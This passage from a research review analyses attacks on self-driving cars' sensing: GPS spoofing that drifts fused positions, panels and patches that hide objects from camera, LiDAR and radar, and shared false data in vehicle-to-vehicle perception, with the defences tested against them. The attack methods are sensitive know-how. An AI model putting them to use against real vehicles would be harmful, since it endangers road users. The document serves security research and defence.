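| Success, off the road | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Success, into the oncoming lane | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| Average time to leave the road | 16.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Standard deviation of that time | 3.6 s | 12.3 s |

The new attack started during six chosen phases of acceleration or cruising, while FusionRipper started anywhere on the route, so the difference in their results is partly due to timing. FusionRipper also did much worse in this comparison than in Shen and colleagues' own test with tripled errors. Some of that difference may be because Zhang and colleagues' errors included a delay for the attacker's reaction time.

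The researchers also drove a real test vehicle running Apollo at 1 to 4 m/s, about walking to jogging pace, and injected false GPS data into its software. The vehicle hit the kerb both on a straight stretch and in a turn. They give no success rate for these drives, which were too slow to test the effect of high speed.

The paper discusses two defences but tests neither. One would monitor the filter's internal state for anomalies, which Zhang and colleagues expect to work poorly against small changes that accumulate. The other would compare the GPS and LiDAR positions directly. In the example with gains of 0.24 and 0.20, the two positions differ by 1.07 at the second step and by 1.69 at step 12, when the take-over happens. A threshold below 1.69 would therefore catch the attack in time. Real GPS noise might require a higher threshold, especially in cities, where buildings reflect the signals.

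### What is known about spoofing outside the laboratory

GPS spoofing is common. Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels. They also list demonstrations on phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars.

Such counts are weak evidence about gradual attacks on fused positions. A ship at sea normally has no LiDAR map to contradict its GPS, so a spoofer does not need a take-over. The counts also do not record whether any of the false signals moved a position gradually. Investigators who look for implausible positions will more easily find ships that appear to jump inland than ships that appear to drift slightly off course, so a low count of gradual attacks would not show that they are rare.

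The evidence for take-overs in cars comes from recordings, simulations and one slow test vehicle. Legal restrictions kept both research teams from transmitting false signals, and cost was also a reason for Shen and colleagues. The experiments therefore show how the fusion software responds once it receives false positions, but not how often an attacker following a car in traffic could deliver them.

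### Checking the position against lane markings

Both attacks are meant to push a car out of its lane, and a camera can detect the lane. But self-driving systems like Apollo make little use of lane detection for positioning, because it locates the car only within its lane, not on a map. In 2020, Shen and colleagues suggested using lane detection as a cross-check. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a working defence called LD³.

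LD³ calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position and a map, and once from the camera. If the two results differ by r, it updates a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + |r| − b)

The allowance b covers ordinary disagreement, which stayed below 0.6 metres in normal driving. With b at 0.6 and an alarm threshold of 0.1, a single difference of more than 0.7 metres sets off the alarm, and differences between 0.6 and 0.7 metres do so if they persist. The check uses the fused position because raw GPS is much noisier.

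LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks in the main test, with no false alarms and before any car touched a lane line. This is weaker evidence than 562 independent tests would be, because the attacks were different starting points on just four recorded drives, and Shen and colleagues tuned the detector on the same drives. The test may also have made detection too easy. The simulated camera view moved as far in one direction as the fused position moved in the other, so the two appear to have differed by twice the actual error.

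Simulations in which the car responded to its own steering avoid this problem. LD³ again detected every attack, 40 in these simulations, and raised no false alarms.

After LD³ detects an attack, the car still has to stop safely. On one motorway recording, a car that braked while steering by the fused position would have left its lane in more than 75% of the attacks, even though LD³ had detected every one. LD³ therefore combines the camera and the fused position while the car brakes, giving less weight to whichever shows the larger deviation over time. With this method, every car stopped within its lane. However, an attacker can still force the car to stop in traffic.

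An attacker who knows about LD³ can try to stay below its threshold. Shen and colleagues calculate that this limits the deviation to 0.7 metres, rising to 0.99 metres if the attacker can exploit an average camera error and 1.29 metres if the error is rare and large. They consider such precise control unrealistic and note that even 1.29 metres is just short of the 1.3 metres needed to leave the lane on the local roads they tested. The margin disappears on narrower roads, and the 2020 study put the distance needed to leave a local road at 0.895 metres.

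LD³ also needs lane markings, so it switches off at junctions. Only 15 of 1,813 FusionRipper attacks reached their goal where there were no markings. The researchers were reassured that the attacker couldn't predict when a take-over would happen. Ghost Navigator weakens that argument because its timing is more predictable and it targets cars that are turning or pulling away, as they often do at junctions. None of these studies tested LD³ against Ghost Navigator.

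### Other replies to the attack

A car could instead compare its GPS position with the position predicted from its control inputs and a model of how it moves. This method works well for drones, but Shen and colleagues found that it did little better than guessing on their recorded drives. On one drive, the prediction was off by an average of 1.08 metres within a second, which is more than the error the check was supposed to detect.

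*Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) proposes a way to keep spoofing GPS despite checks that use a vehicle's internal motion sensors.

Authenticated satellite signals would stop attackers from inventing positions freely. Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, note that Europe's Galileo system now offers authentication, but that most self-driving vehicles on the road have older receivers that cannot use it. Attackers can also record authentic signals and replay them with a delay.

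Aldeen and colleagues propose a different check. An AI model describes the car's manoeuvre from camera images and motion data, and the system compares this description with the manoeuvre implied by the GPS positions. On drives in Alabama, the check caught every false turn, every false report of movement while the car was standing still, and 88% to 93% of attacks that froze the reported position. The model would still describe a car that has drifted a metre sideways as driving straight ahead, and Aldeen and colleagues exclude such attacks from their method's main scope.

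## Can a camera, a LiDAR and a radar be misled about the same object?

A self-driving car has to estimate its own position and the positions of other objects, and most designs use several kinds of sensor for this. A camera records colour and texture but gives only a rough idea of distance. LiDAR measures distance precisely with laser pulses, and radar measures it with radio waves, which work well in fog and rain. An attacker can mislead all three about the same object. In road tests published in 2024, two cardboard panels with a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre hid a car from all three sensors 90% of the time. Depending on how the car combines the sensors' data, an attacker may not need to mislead every sensor.

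### Merging detections and merging features

In *decision-level* fusion, each sensor has its own detector. Each detector produces a list of objects, with a box around each object and a confidence score, and another program merges the lists. Apollo works this way, as does Autoware, another open-source driving system. The program needs a rule for cases where the detectors disagree, and the rule determines what an attacker has to do:

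| Rule | To hide a real object | To create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough | Mislead every sensor | Mislead one sensor |
| All sensors must agree | Mislead one sensor | Mislead every sensor |
| Two out of three must agree | Mislead two sensors | Mislead two sensors |

The program must also match detections that belong to the same object. A common method projects the LiDAR box onto the camera image and divides the area it shares with the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. If this overlap exceeds a threshold, the program treats the two detections as one object. Where the sensors have to agree, a false object in the LiDAR data must therefore line up with something in the camera image.

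*Cascaded* fusion uses the detections from one sensor to decide where to look in the data from another. If the camera's detector misses a pedestrian, the system may never examine the LiDAR points in that direction, so misleading the camera alone may be enough to hide the pedestrian.

In *feature-level* fusion, neural networks turn each sensor's data into numbers called features, and another network detects objects from the combined features. An attacker only has to shift the combined features far enough in a direction that causes an error. Because the sensors don't produce separate detections, an accurate sensor can't overrule the result.

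### False LiDAR points in line with a real car

A camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance. A point 1 metre left and 20 metres ahead lands on the same pixel as a point 2 metres left and 40 metres ahead. An object's box in the image therefore only narrows its position to a *frustum*, a region that widens with distance. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) used this ambiguity to attack camera-LiDAR fusion without altering the camera image.

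In one study, an attacker sent laser pulses that the LiDAR recorded as up to 200 extra points. The attacker first placed these points without regard to what the camera showed, as in earlier attacks on LiDAR-only systems. Fusion protected well against this, and for some systems fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The attacker then placed the points inside a real vehicle's frustum, the region of space that the vehicle's outline in the camera image could correspond to, so that the genuine image appeared to confirm them. All eight systems tested, five with fusion and three with LiDAR only, were significantly vulnerable to this second attack. It could create a false vehicle, hide a real one, or shift a real one to a different distance. The attacker needed to know the real vehicle's approximate position but nothing about the software.

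The false points do not have to match the image perfectly. Suppose a real car is 40 metres away and the attacker creates a false one of the same size in the same direction. At 30 metres, the false car would look a third wider and taller than the real one, and their bounding boxes would overlap by 56% if they shared a centre. At 20 metres, the overlap would fall to 25%. A system that requires a 50% overlap would accept the false car at 30 metres but not at 20.

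This attack alters only the LiDAR data, so it does not combine perturbations across sensors. It does need several LiDAR points in combination, since a single stray point is unlikely to pass for a car. The comparison tests where the attacker puts them. A cluster away from any real object usually fails against fusion, but one lined up with a real vehicle can succeed because the unaltered camera data supports it.

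Hallyburton and colleagues ran more than 75 million test cases, mostly on recorded data, but their physical evidence is thinner. They showed that existing hardware can carry out the attack, but noted that real lasers had so far had only mild success at creating false objects. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, a short summary of the work, lists three specialised defences that did not detect the attack. One looks for objects whose "shadow" in the laser scan is abnormal. According to the summary, the results only suggest that the attack would also pass a fourth defence, which compares camera and LiDAR data.

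### Hiding an object from every sensor

If a car reacts when any one sensor detects an object, an attacker who wants to hide that object has to mislead every sensor. In 2021, researchers did this for a camera and a LiDAR by reshaping one object. They moved points on the surface of a computer model of a traffic cone by a few centimetres, which made the cone look worn or dented. The cone's shape determines both where laser pulses bounce back and how it appears in an image, so the same dents can mislead both detectors.

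The researchers inserted the dented cone into 100 recorded street scenes, and both detectors missed it in all of them. Random dents of about the same size worked in 8% of scenes. The researchers also 3D-printed a small version of the dented cone and placed it on a model road. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, and missed an ordinary cone at one of 20. In simulated drives, Apollo hit the dented cone in all 100 runs and always stopped for the ordinary one.

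In these tests, an attack counted as successful only if both detectors failed, so the results do not show how the car would respond to a shape that misled only one. The change was still far from harmless to each sensor's own detector. In an early test with a real LiDAR on a road, the detector found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 scans and a reshaped one in 1 of 108.

Radar is harder to include in a joint attack because most radar attacks transmit signals that must be closely synchronised with the car's own. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with panels that only reflect. Each panel is cardboard with metal foil and a printed colour pattern. The foil deflects radar waves away from the car, which weakens the echo from the vehicle behind the panel. Radar systems ignore weak echoes to avoid false alarms, so the panels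 do not have to cover the whole vehicle. The pattern misleads the camera's detector, and the panel's position changes the LiDAR points.

Zhu and colleagues drove a Lincoln MKZ with all three sensors towards another car, closing from 30 metres to 5. Two ordinary drones held the panels in place. The LiDAR, camera and radar detectors found the car in 97%, 99% and 100% of frames without the panels, and in 4%, 7% and 0% with them. With the panels in place, at least one detector found the car in about 10% of frames. Panels fixed to the target car itself, disguised as an advertisement and part of a roof sign, worked about as well.

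The evidence on partial attacks comes from 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar signals. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used a 3D-printed object on the target's roof, an earlier design for attacking cameras and LiDAR. They also tried their own panels in positions chosen by less effective methods.

| Attack | LiDAR misses the car | Camera misses | Radar misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
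| Object on the roof | 49% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Panels at random positions | 7% | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| Panels designed by a general-purpose search | 67% | 79% | 65% | 34% |
| Panels designed by the full method | 98% | 97% | 99% | 94% |

The roof object hid the car from the camera almost every time and from the LiDAR about half the time. This had little or no effect on the combined result, because the radar still detected the car in every scene. In that sense, misleading the camera was harmless on its own. The comparison with the panels doesn't isolate the effect of misleading the radar, because the roof object differs from the panels in other ways too.

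In every row, the last figure is close to the product of the other three. For the general-purpose search, for example, 0.67 × 0.79 × 0.65 is 0.34. The three detectors therefore failed together about as often as they would if their failures were independent. If that holds, an attacker who wants to hide a car from all three in 90% of frames has to defeat each one in about 97%.

How much each panel contributes is less clear. The design method starts with three panels and removes any parts that do little for the attack. An average of 2.41 panels remained in the recorded scenes, which suggests that one is usually too few. Testing the attack with one of the panels removed would give stronger evidence.

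Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detection software in full, chooses the road and the target car, and simulates the approach beforehand. The panels worked about as well even when they were up to 15 centimetres out of position, and the drones' average error was 10 centimetres.

### When one sensor is enough

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker could defeat camera-LiDAR fusion by attacking only the camera. This looked unpromising because LiDAR contributes more to locating objects in three dimensions, and LiDAR-only systems are usually much more accurate than camera-only ones.

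They explain why it can still work with a single layer of a neural network. In its simplest form, with one camera feature a and one LiDAR feature b, the fused feature is

c = w₁a + w₂b.

If the attacker changes the camera feature a by Δ, the combined value c changes by w₁Δ, whatever the LiDAR measures. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the camera and 0.7 for the LiDAR, both features are 1 when a car is present, and the system reports a car if c is above 0.5. Removing the camera's contribution leaves c at 0.7, so the system still reports the car. But if an altered image pushes the camera feature to −1, c falls to 0.4 and the system no longer reports the car, even though the LiDAR data are correct.

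A sensor's importance in normal driving is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attacker can do through it, because losing a sensor is a different problem from having it supply strong evidence in the wrong direction. The simple weighted sum, unlike a filter with a residual test, does not limit how far one input can shift the result.

Cheng and colleagues tested printed patches against five feature-level fusion systems, using data from real vehicle sensors. They first searched for the parts of the image that most affected each system. In two of the systems, changes to the background could hide nearby objects, so a patch on the road or a wall was enough. For these two, *mean average precision* dropped from 0.824 to 0.353. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The other systems were sensitive mainly to changes on the object itself.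 Patches attached to a target object worked against all five systems and cut the object's average detection score from 0.727 to 0.151.

These results are strong evidence that an attacker doesn't have to mislead several sensors at once. The patches leave the LiDAR data untouched, and the change to the camera image is harmful on its own. However, Cheng and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the system.

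Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each sensor affects the result. They varied the position, angle and colour of their panels separately, recorded the largest change in the fused detection score each time, and converted the changes into shares:

| System | Type of fusion | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBFusion | Decision-level | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | Feature-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | not used |
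| Radarnet | Feature-level | 0.90 | not used | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | Feature-level | not used | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| HD-FPNet | Cascaded | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| RRPN | Cascaded | not used | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The decision-level system relied on all three sensors about equally, while each of the other systems relied mostly on one. RRPN uses a camera and a radar, but an attacker needs to do little more than mislead the radar. Zhu and colleagues may have overestimated the LiDAR shares, because they measured them by moving the panels, and in their tests moving a panel affected the camera and radar detectors at least as strongly as the LiDAR detector.

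Fusion protects best against attacks that hide an object when each sensor produces its own detection, the car acts on any one of them, and at least one sensor is beyond the attacker's reach. However, a false object in a single sensor's data may then be enough to make the car brake. Learned fusion is usually more accurate in normal conditions, and most of the accurate recent systems that Cheng and colleagues describe use it, but it does not guarantee that an accurate sensor's data will outweigh misleading data from the others.

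### Two pedestrians with half a pattern each

An attacker can also divide a change among several objects in front of one camera. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Deception* by putting a picture of a red flower on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians. They altered the picture so that a detector would tend to mistake it for a stop sign. A T-shirt is much smaller than a stop sign, so they split the picture between two pedestrians and lined up the halves from the camera's point of view.

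The target was Simlingo, a driving program that interprets camera images with a language model. The researchers chose it from 27 programs because it was the only one that reliably obeyed stop signs. They removed the stop sign from a junction in the CARLA driving simulator, put the pedestrians there instead, and ran each version ten times. A run counted as a success if the car stopped completely and the program reported a stop sign as the reason.

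When the pedestrians stood still, the car never stopped for a supposed sign. The results were different when they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed:

| Shirts | Full stops in ten runs |
|---|---|
| One pedestrian with the whole altered picture | 0 |
| Two pedestrians, each with half of it | 5 |
| Two pedestrians, only the left half altered and shown | 3 |
| Two pedestrians, only the right half altered and shown | 2 |
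| Two pedestrians, each with half of the unaltered flower | 3 |
| Two pedestrians in plain shirts | 1 |

The attack failed in all ten runs with one pedestrian and succeeded in five of ten with two, which suggests that the pedestrians are harmless individually and work only together. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the second pedestrian probably matters.

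The rest of the table weakens the case for the combined pattern. Either half could stop the car when the second pedestrian wore a plain shirt, and the two halves' separate successes add up to five, the same number they achieved together. The ordinary flower worked in three runs, compared with five for the full pattern. A gap that size would arise by chance about 65% of the time, so the experiment does not show that the hidden alteration contributes anything. Even the gap between the full pattern and plain shirts, five to one, would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

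Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that the flower alone was effective and that the pedestrians' presence probably made the car more cautious. The program also reported stop signs at this junction when there were no pedestrians. A few dozen more runs of each version would help separate the effects of the pattern, the red flower and the second person.

### From a false detection to the brakes

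The same experiment shows that a perception error need not cause an accident. With one walking pedestrian in the altered shirt, Simlingo reported a stop sign about 11 times per run and a pedestrian about four times, yet the car never stopped. The number of errors also did not reliably predict whether the car would stop. Two pedestrians standing still produced about 26 stop-sign reports per run and no stops, while two walking produced about 22 reports per run and stopped the car in half the runs. The researchers think movement kept the pattern in view for longer, so the car had already slowed down when it reached the junction.

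Tracking software in driving systems also filters out brief errors, usually by accepting an object only after several detections within a short time. If the software required three detections in five frames, a false object that appeared at random in 24% of frames would pass in only about 9% of five-frame windows. The rule therefore blocks many short-lived attacks.

But tracking can also help an attacker hide an object. In the road tests by Zhu and colleagues, at least one detector found the target car in 24% of frames once it was between 5 and 10 metres away. By the same calculation, the tracker would usually discard those correct detections as errors. At 10 metres it may also be too late to brake. When the researchers fed the altered detections into Apollo's planning software, the simulated car hit the target in both road scenes. Without the panels it stopped 8 metres short. This links the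 errors to a collision through the planner's output, not in a live drive.

It is not known how often, in general, such errors affect steering or braking. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and compares their targets, methods and test conditions. It classifies attackers' goals by the intended perception error, such as a missed object or a misread lane, but its comparison does not record whether the car then braked or swerved. Success rates from the 48 studies therefore cannot be combined into a rate of dangerous manoeuvres.

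Only seven of the 48 studies attacked fusion, and Khan and colleagues say three of those altered a single sensor. Sixteen studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they described. Only 15 included real-world tests. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of such tests to the cost of instrumented cars and closed test tracks, and to the difficulty of synchronising attacks on several sensors.

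They claimed a combined effect in their own demonstration but did not establish one. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and matching points into the LiDAR data, and the detector reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74. The demonstration was entirely digital and did not test either change alone. The detector was PointPillars, which the same review elsewhere describes as processing LiDAR data. Unless they had adapted it to use images, the false LiDAR points alone may have produced the detection.

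Zhu and colleagues' test drives are the most direct physical evidence here that one set of objects can defeat all three sensors. Their car travelled at up to 20 miles per hour and used YOLOv3 (2018) for the camera and PointPillars (2019) for the LiDAR. The drives show that adding radar does not rule out such an attack, but they don't show how a current commercial system, with newer detectors and several overlapping cameras and LiDARs, would respond to the same panels.

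## What happens when vehicles share what they see and one of them lies slightly?

A parked lorry can hide a pedestrian from a car's camera, LiDAR and radar. In *collaborative perception*, vehicles send each other sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. The receiving car then depends on sensors it does not control. In simulations from 2026, one vehicle sent false data that made another car appear up to half a metre from its true position, and the receiving car often braked on a clear road.

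### Raw data, features or finished detections

Vehicles can share data at three stages. In *early fusion*, they send raw measurements, usually LiDAR points, which keep the most detail but use a lot of bandwidth. In *intermediate fusion*, or feature-level fusion, each vehicle sends a map of features as seen from above, and the receiving car runs its detector on the combined maps. In *late fusion*, or decision-level fusion, they send only finished detections. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) notes that this saves bandwidth but makes the results more uncertain. Most recent research deals with intermediate fusion.

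Late fusion is the easiest to attack. A dishonest vehicle sends a bounding box in the wrong place, and that box can replace the correct one when the receiving car removes duplicates. In early fusion, the attacker has to invent physically plausible LiDAR points. Intermediate fusion is even harder to attack, because the false features must outweigh those from honest vehicles that see the same object.

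### Why a valid identity is not enough

A digital signature proves which vehicle sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the content is true. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who alters their own car's data to influence traffic for personal gain. The false data would still carry a valid signature, as they would if an outsider had taken over the car's software.

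A vehicle that isn't malicious can still share false data if its own sensor input is attacked. In *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025) attacked the camera images of one of two small drones. The drones coordinated their movements using the positions they exchanged, so errors in one drone's images could also affect the other.

The receiving car therefore has to judge the content, usually by comparing it with what other vehicles report. This works fairly well against large lies. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes data fabrication attacks that succeeded over 86% of the time in simulation, and a check that detected 91.5% of the attacks with a 3% false alarm rate.

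### Moving a real car by half a metre

Three years later, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, tested a subtler deception. Their attacker shifts the apparent position of a real car near the victim, rather than inventing or hiding one. The attacker calculates what a LiDAR would record if that car stood slightly to one side, converts the result into features and amplifies them to outweigh the genuine ones. A small neural network then makes corrections. The whole process takes about 36 milliseconds, less than the interval between two LiDAR frames.

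The first tests used single frames, with 300 cases from the simulated dataset OPV2V and 200 from V2X-Real, a dataset recorded by real vehicles and roadside sensors. The attacker tried to move a car by 0.5 to 2 metres. An attempt succeeded if the detected box overlapped the attacker's intended box by more than 50%, measured in the same way as for camera and LiDAR boxes. On the simulated data, the success rate was 75% against the fusion network AttFusion, 94% against V2VNet and 93% against CoBEVT. On the real-world data, it was 76% against AttFusion. The attack also worked in 87.5% of cases when the victim used a different type of network from the attacker's.

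This definition of success is generous. A car 4 metres long that moves 1 metre forwards still overlaps its old position by 60%, so the smallest shifts can count as successes even if the attack does nothing. An older attack that left the average overlap almost unchanged was counted as successful in 9% to 15% of the simulated cases. When success required 70% overlap, the new attack's success rates on the simulated data were 34% to 57%.

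### From a small shift to a false lane change

A half-metre error in a single frame is unlikely to make a car brake. But a driving system also links detections from successive frames into a track, estimates each object's speed and direction, predicts its path and plans around it, and errors can grow from one step to the next.

Suppose a car is driving in the lane next to the victim's, and false data place it 0, 0.25 and 0.5 metres too close to the victim in three successive frames, a tenth of a second apart. The car seems to have moved half a metre sideways in a fifth of a second, a speed of 2.5 metres per second. A predictor that used this speed unchanged would forecast another 5 metres of sideways movement in the next two seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. Trackers smooth their input, but even if smoothing left only 40% of the false speed, the forecast would still be 2 metres.

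The position error here never exceeds half a metre, unlike in the drifting filters described earlier. The harm comes from the false speed, which the predictor multiplies by the number of seconds it predicts ahead.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues attacked three frames in a row, never moving the car more than 0.5 metres from its true position, and revised the plan after each frame. They used 102 traffic situations from OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real, all with a car close to the victim. They measured the average distance between the car's predicted and true paths, and how often the car was predicted to come within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking.

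| Attacker's access to the victim's predictor | Deviation, simulated data | Within 3 m, simulated data | Deviation, real-world data | Within 3 m, real-world data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 9.7–9.8 m | 25–46% | 5.7 m | 11% |
| Can only query it | 2.4–2.7 m | 19–28% | 5.6 m | 7% |
| None; plans with a different one | 5.1–5.3 m | 38–50% | 5.2 m | 9% |

The study's headline figure, an average deviation of up to 10 metres, comes from the first row. The attacker in that row has full access to the victim's prediction software, although the study's description of a realistic attacker rules out such access. A few very large errors also raise the average, since the median deviation was only about 3 metres. On the real-world data, the predictor was off by about 3 metres even without an attack.

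A large deviation is not always dangerous either. In the first row's tests on AttFusion with simulated data, the attack brought the predicted path closer to the victim in only 45% of cases, and the average closest distance fell from 4.63 to 4.40 metres. In one failed attack, the predicted path was off by 6.6 metres but curved away from the victim. The share of cases within 3 metres is therefore the better measure of danger, and it is much lower on real-world data. The 102 simulated cases also came from only 13 driving scenarios, so they are less varied than 102 separate scenarios would be.

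### Does the victim brake?

Recorded traffic cannot react to an attack, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a driving system in the CARLA simulator, where the victim perceived, planned and drove in every frame. In the *move-in* tests, the attacker made a car in the next lane seem to enter the victim's lane. The victim braked without reason in 9 of 12 runs. The attack slowed it by 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second.

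In the *move-out* tests, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the attacker made it appear to be clear of the lane. The victim braked later in 4 of 10 runs, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Some runs ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

These runs show that a half-metre lie can carry through from perception to braking. There were too few runs to estimate precisely how often it would, and the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95% for the first test and from 12% to 74% for the second. On some roads where the attack had worked, the victim did not brake when the researchers repeated the run. The victim was also driving at only about 22 km/h, and its sole partner was the attacker, so no third vehicle could contradict the false data.

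### Why the joint checks miss it

All the defences Zhang and colleagues tested are joint checks, which judge several inputs together, but most are too coarse to detect this attack.

The 2023 check, called CAD, compares maps of occupied and free space from several vehicles. It raises an alarm if the maps conflict over a large enough area, about 2.7 square metres according to Zhang and colleagues. A fake car measuring 4 by 1.8 metres covers 7.2 square metres, but moving a real car half a metre sideways puts only 2 square metres in conflict. The study's appendix gives a lower threshold of 1.7 square metres, which should catch that shift. Yet on simulated data, CAD detected only 5% to 13% of the three-frame attacks, compared with 47% to 73% of the single-frame attacks, which used larger shifts.

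ROBOSAC and MATE, two other defences, check whether bounding boxes from different vehicles match. A box half a metre out of place still overlaps the correct one, so both defences count it as a match.

LUCIA, a fourth defence, compares each vehicle's whole feature map with the others and gives less weight to vehicles whose maps differ a lot. The attack changes only about 50 of the map's roughly 140,000 locations, so it barely affects the average difference. The attacker's trust score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

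Averaging worked well for the ten sensors earlier because the attacker had shifted every one of them. If an attacker shifts only k of N values, each by one standard deviation of its independent noise, the average moves by k/√N standard errors. For 50 of 140,000 locations, that is 0.13 standard errors, too small for any test to detect. Averaging only the 400 locations around the car raises the shift to 2.5 standard errors, and averaging only the 50 altered locations raises it to about 7. A joint check therefore works best when it combines exactly the inputs the attacker changed.

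### Checking the objects that matter next

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, PoseGuard, uses this idea. It first picks out objects that could affect the car's next driving decision, for instance by testing whether a half-metre shift would bring an object's predicted path into conflict with the car's own. It then compares each object's detection from the shared data with its detection from the car's own sensors. If the two disagree, it compares the vehicles' features in the small area around the object.

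With a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected 58% to 84% of the three-frame attacks on simulated data, while the earlier methods detected at most about 13%. On the real-world data it detected only 49% to 53%. In the CARLA runs it detected the attack all 22 times.

These rates cover only the last step, because the comparison assumed PoseGuard had already selected the right object, so the false alarm rate of the complete system is unknown. If the last step ran on one object ten times a second, a 5% rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, though the earlier steps should make it run much less often. Zhang and colleagues also do not specify what the car should do after an alarm.

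A more serious weakness is that PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification of the false features. The single-frame tests included a simpler version of the attack, without amplification or the correcting network:

| Network and data | Full attack succeeds | PoseGuard detects it | Simpler attack succeeds | PoseGuard detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 75% | 96% | 42% | 9% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 94% | 99% | 68% | 15% |
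| CoBEVT, simulated | 93% | 98% | 62% | 10% |
| AttFusion, real-world | 76% | 81% | 58% | 9% |

If success and detection are independent, the simpler attack succeeds unnoticed in 38% to 58% of cases, and the full attack in 1% to 15%. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard would probably choose the simpler attack despite its lower success rate. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between strength and stealth, and say PoseGuard is not a guaranteed defence. They did not test an attacker who adapts to PoseGuard, or the simpler attack over several frames, so the detection rates apply only to attackers who ignore the defence.

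The assumption that the attacker knows the perception network is easier to justify. Vehicles that share features usually run the same network, so an attacker can study the copy in their own car. However, all the networks tested were academic, and a manufacturer's system might contain checks that outsiders don't know about.

### When several vehicles lie

A second dishonest vehicle can make the first look more trustworthy. Suppose a defence judges each of four vehicles by how much its features differ, on average, from those of the other three. Honest vehicles differ from each other by 1, and a dishonest one differs from them by 2. A single liar scores 2.0 and each honest vehicle scores 1.33, so the liar stands out. If two liars send identical features, each liar scores 1.33 and each honest vehicle scores 1.67, so the honest vehicles look more suspicious.

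He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, measured this effect on simulated traffic, using an attack that keeps the false features similar to normal ones. Their defence, GLST, compares whole feature maps as LUCIA does, but also checks important regions separately and compares the spatial pattern with the receiving car's own. The table gives average precision, which was 0.91 without an attack:

| Dishonest vehicles | No defence | LUCIA | ROBOSAC | GLST |
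|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

LUCIA works well against one attacker but is almost useless against two, even though the attackers chose their changes independently. Attackers who coordinated might do more damage. ROBOSAC's score improves when a second attacker joins, which is hard to explain and suggests that small differences in the table mean little. GLST's regional check should suit local changes better than LUCIA's global one, but He and colleagues did not test it against half-metre shifts.

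Adding attackers helped less when the goal was to shift a car's perceived position. In Zhang and colleagues' single-frame tests, the average overlap with the intended position rose from 0.53 with one attacker to 0.62 with two and 0.64 with three.

GLST assumes that the receiving car can trust its own data. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and uses the previous frame as the reference. In each new frame, its defence splits the vehicles into two groups and tests whether each group's detections resemble those from the frame before. Over several frames, it identifies the attackers as the vehicles whose groups keep failing the test. In simulations with five vehicles, the method identified every attacker, even when there were four.

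This defence relies on attacks causing abrupt changes between frames. The similarity between successive frames was normally about 0.8 and rarely above 0.3 under attack. A car that moves by half a metre would still match its earlier box, so the defence would probably accept the new frame and use it as the next reference. The defence also depends on an attacker's group failing every time, which may not happen if a vehicle lies only occasionally.

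### Attacks that use the defence itself

Checks that compare vehicles' observations need shared data, which can also help an attacker. CAD's occupancy maps show which areas each vehicle can see, and therefore where none has a good view. Tao and colleagues trained a network to use these maps to choose where and when to insert a false object. CAD's success rate against false objects fell to 32%, from 83.5% against an earlier attack. Its success rate against attacks that hide real objects fell much less, from 90.1% to 78.2%.

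*GCP* (2025) proposes a defence that also considers earlier messages from each vehicle, whereas ROBOSAC and MADE, another feature-based check, judge each frame without them. In Tao and colleagues' tests, GCP stopped only 12% to 13% of attempts to create a false object at a chosen place, whether or not the attacker used the new method.

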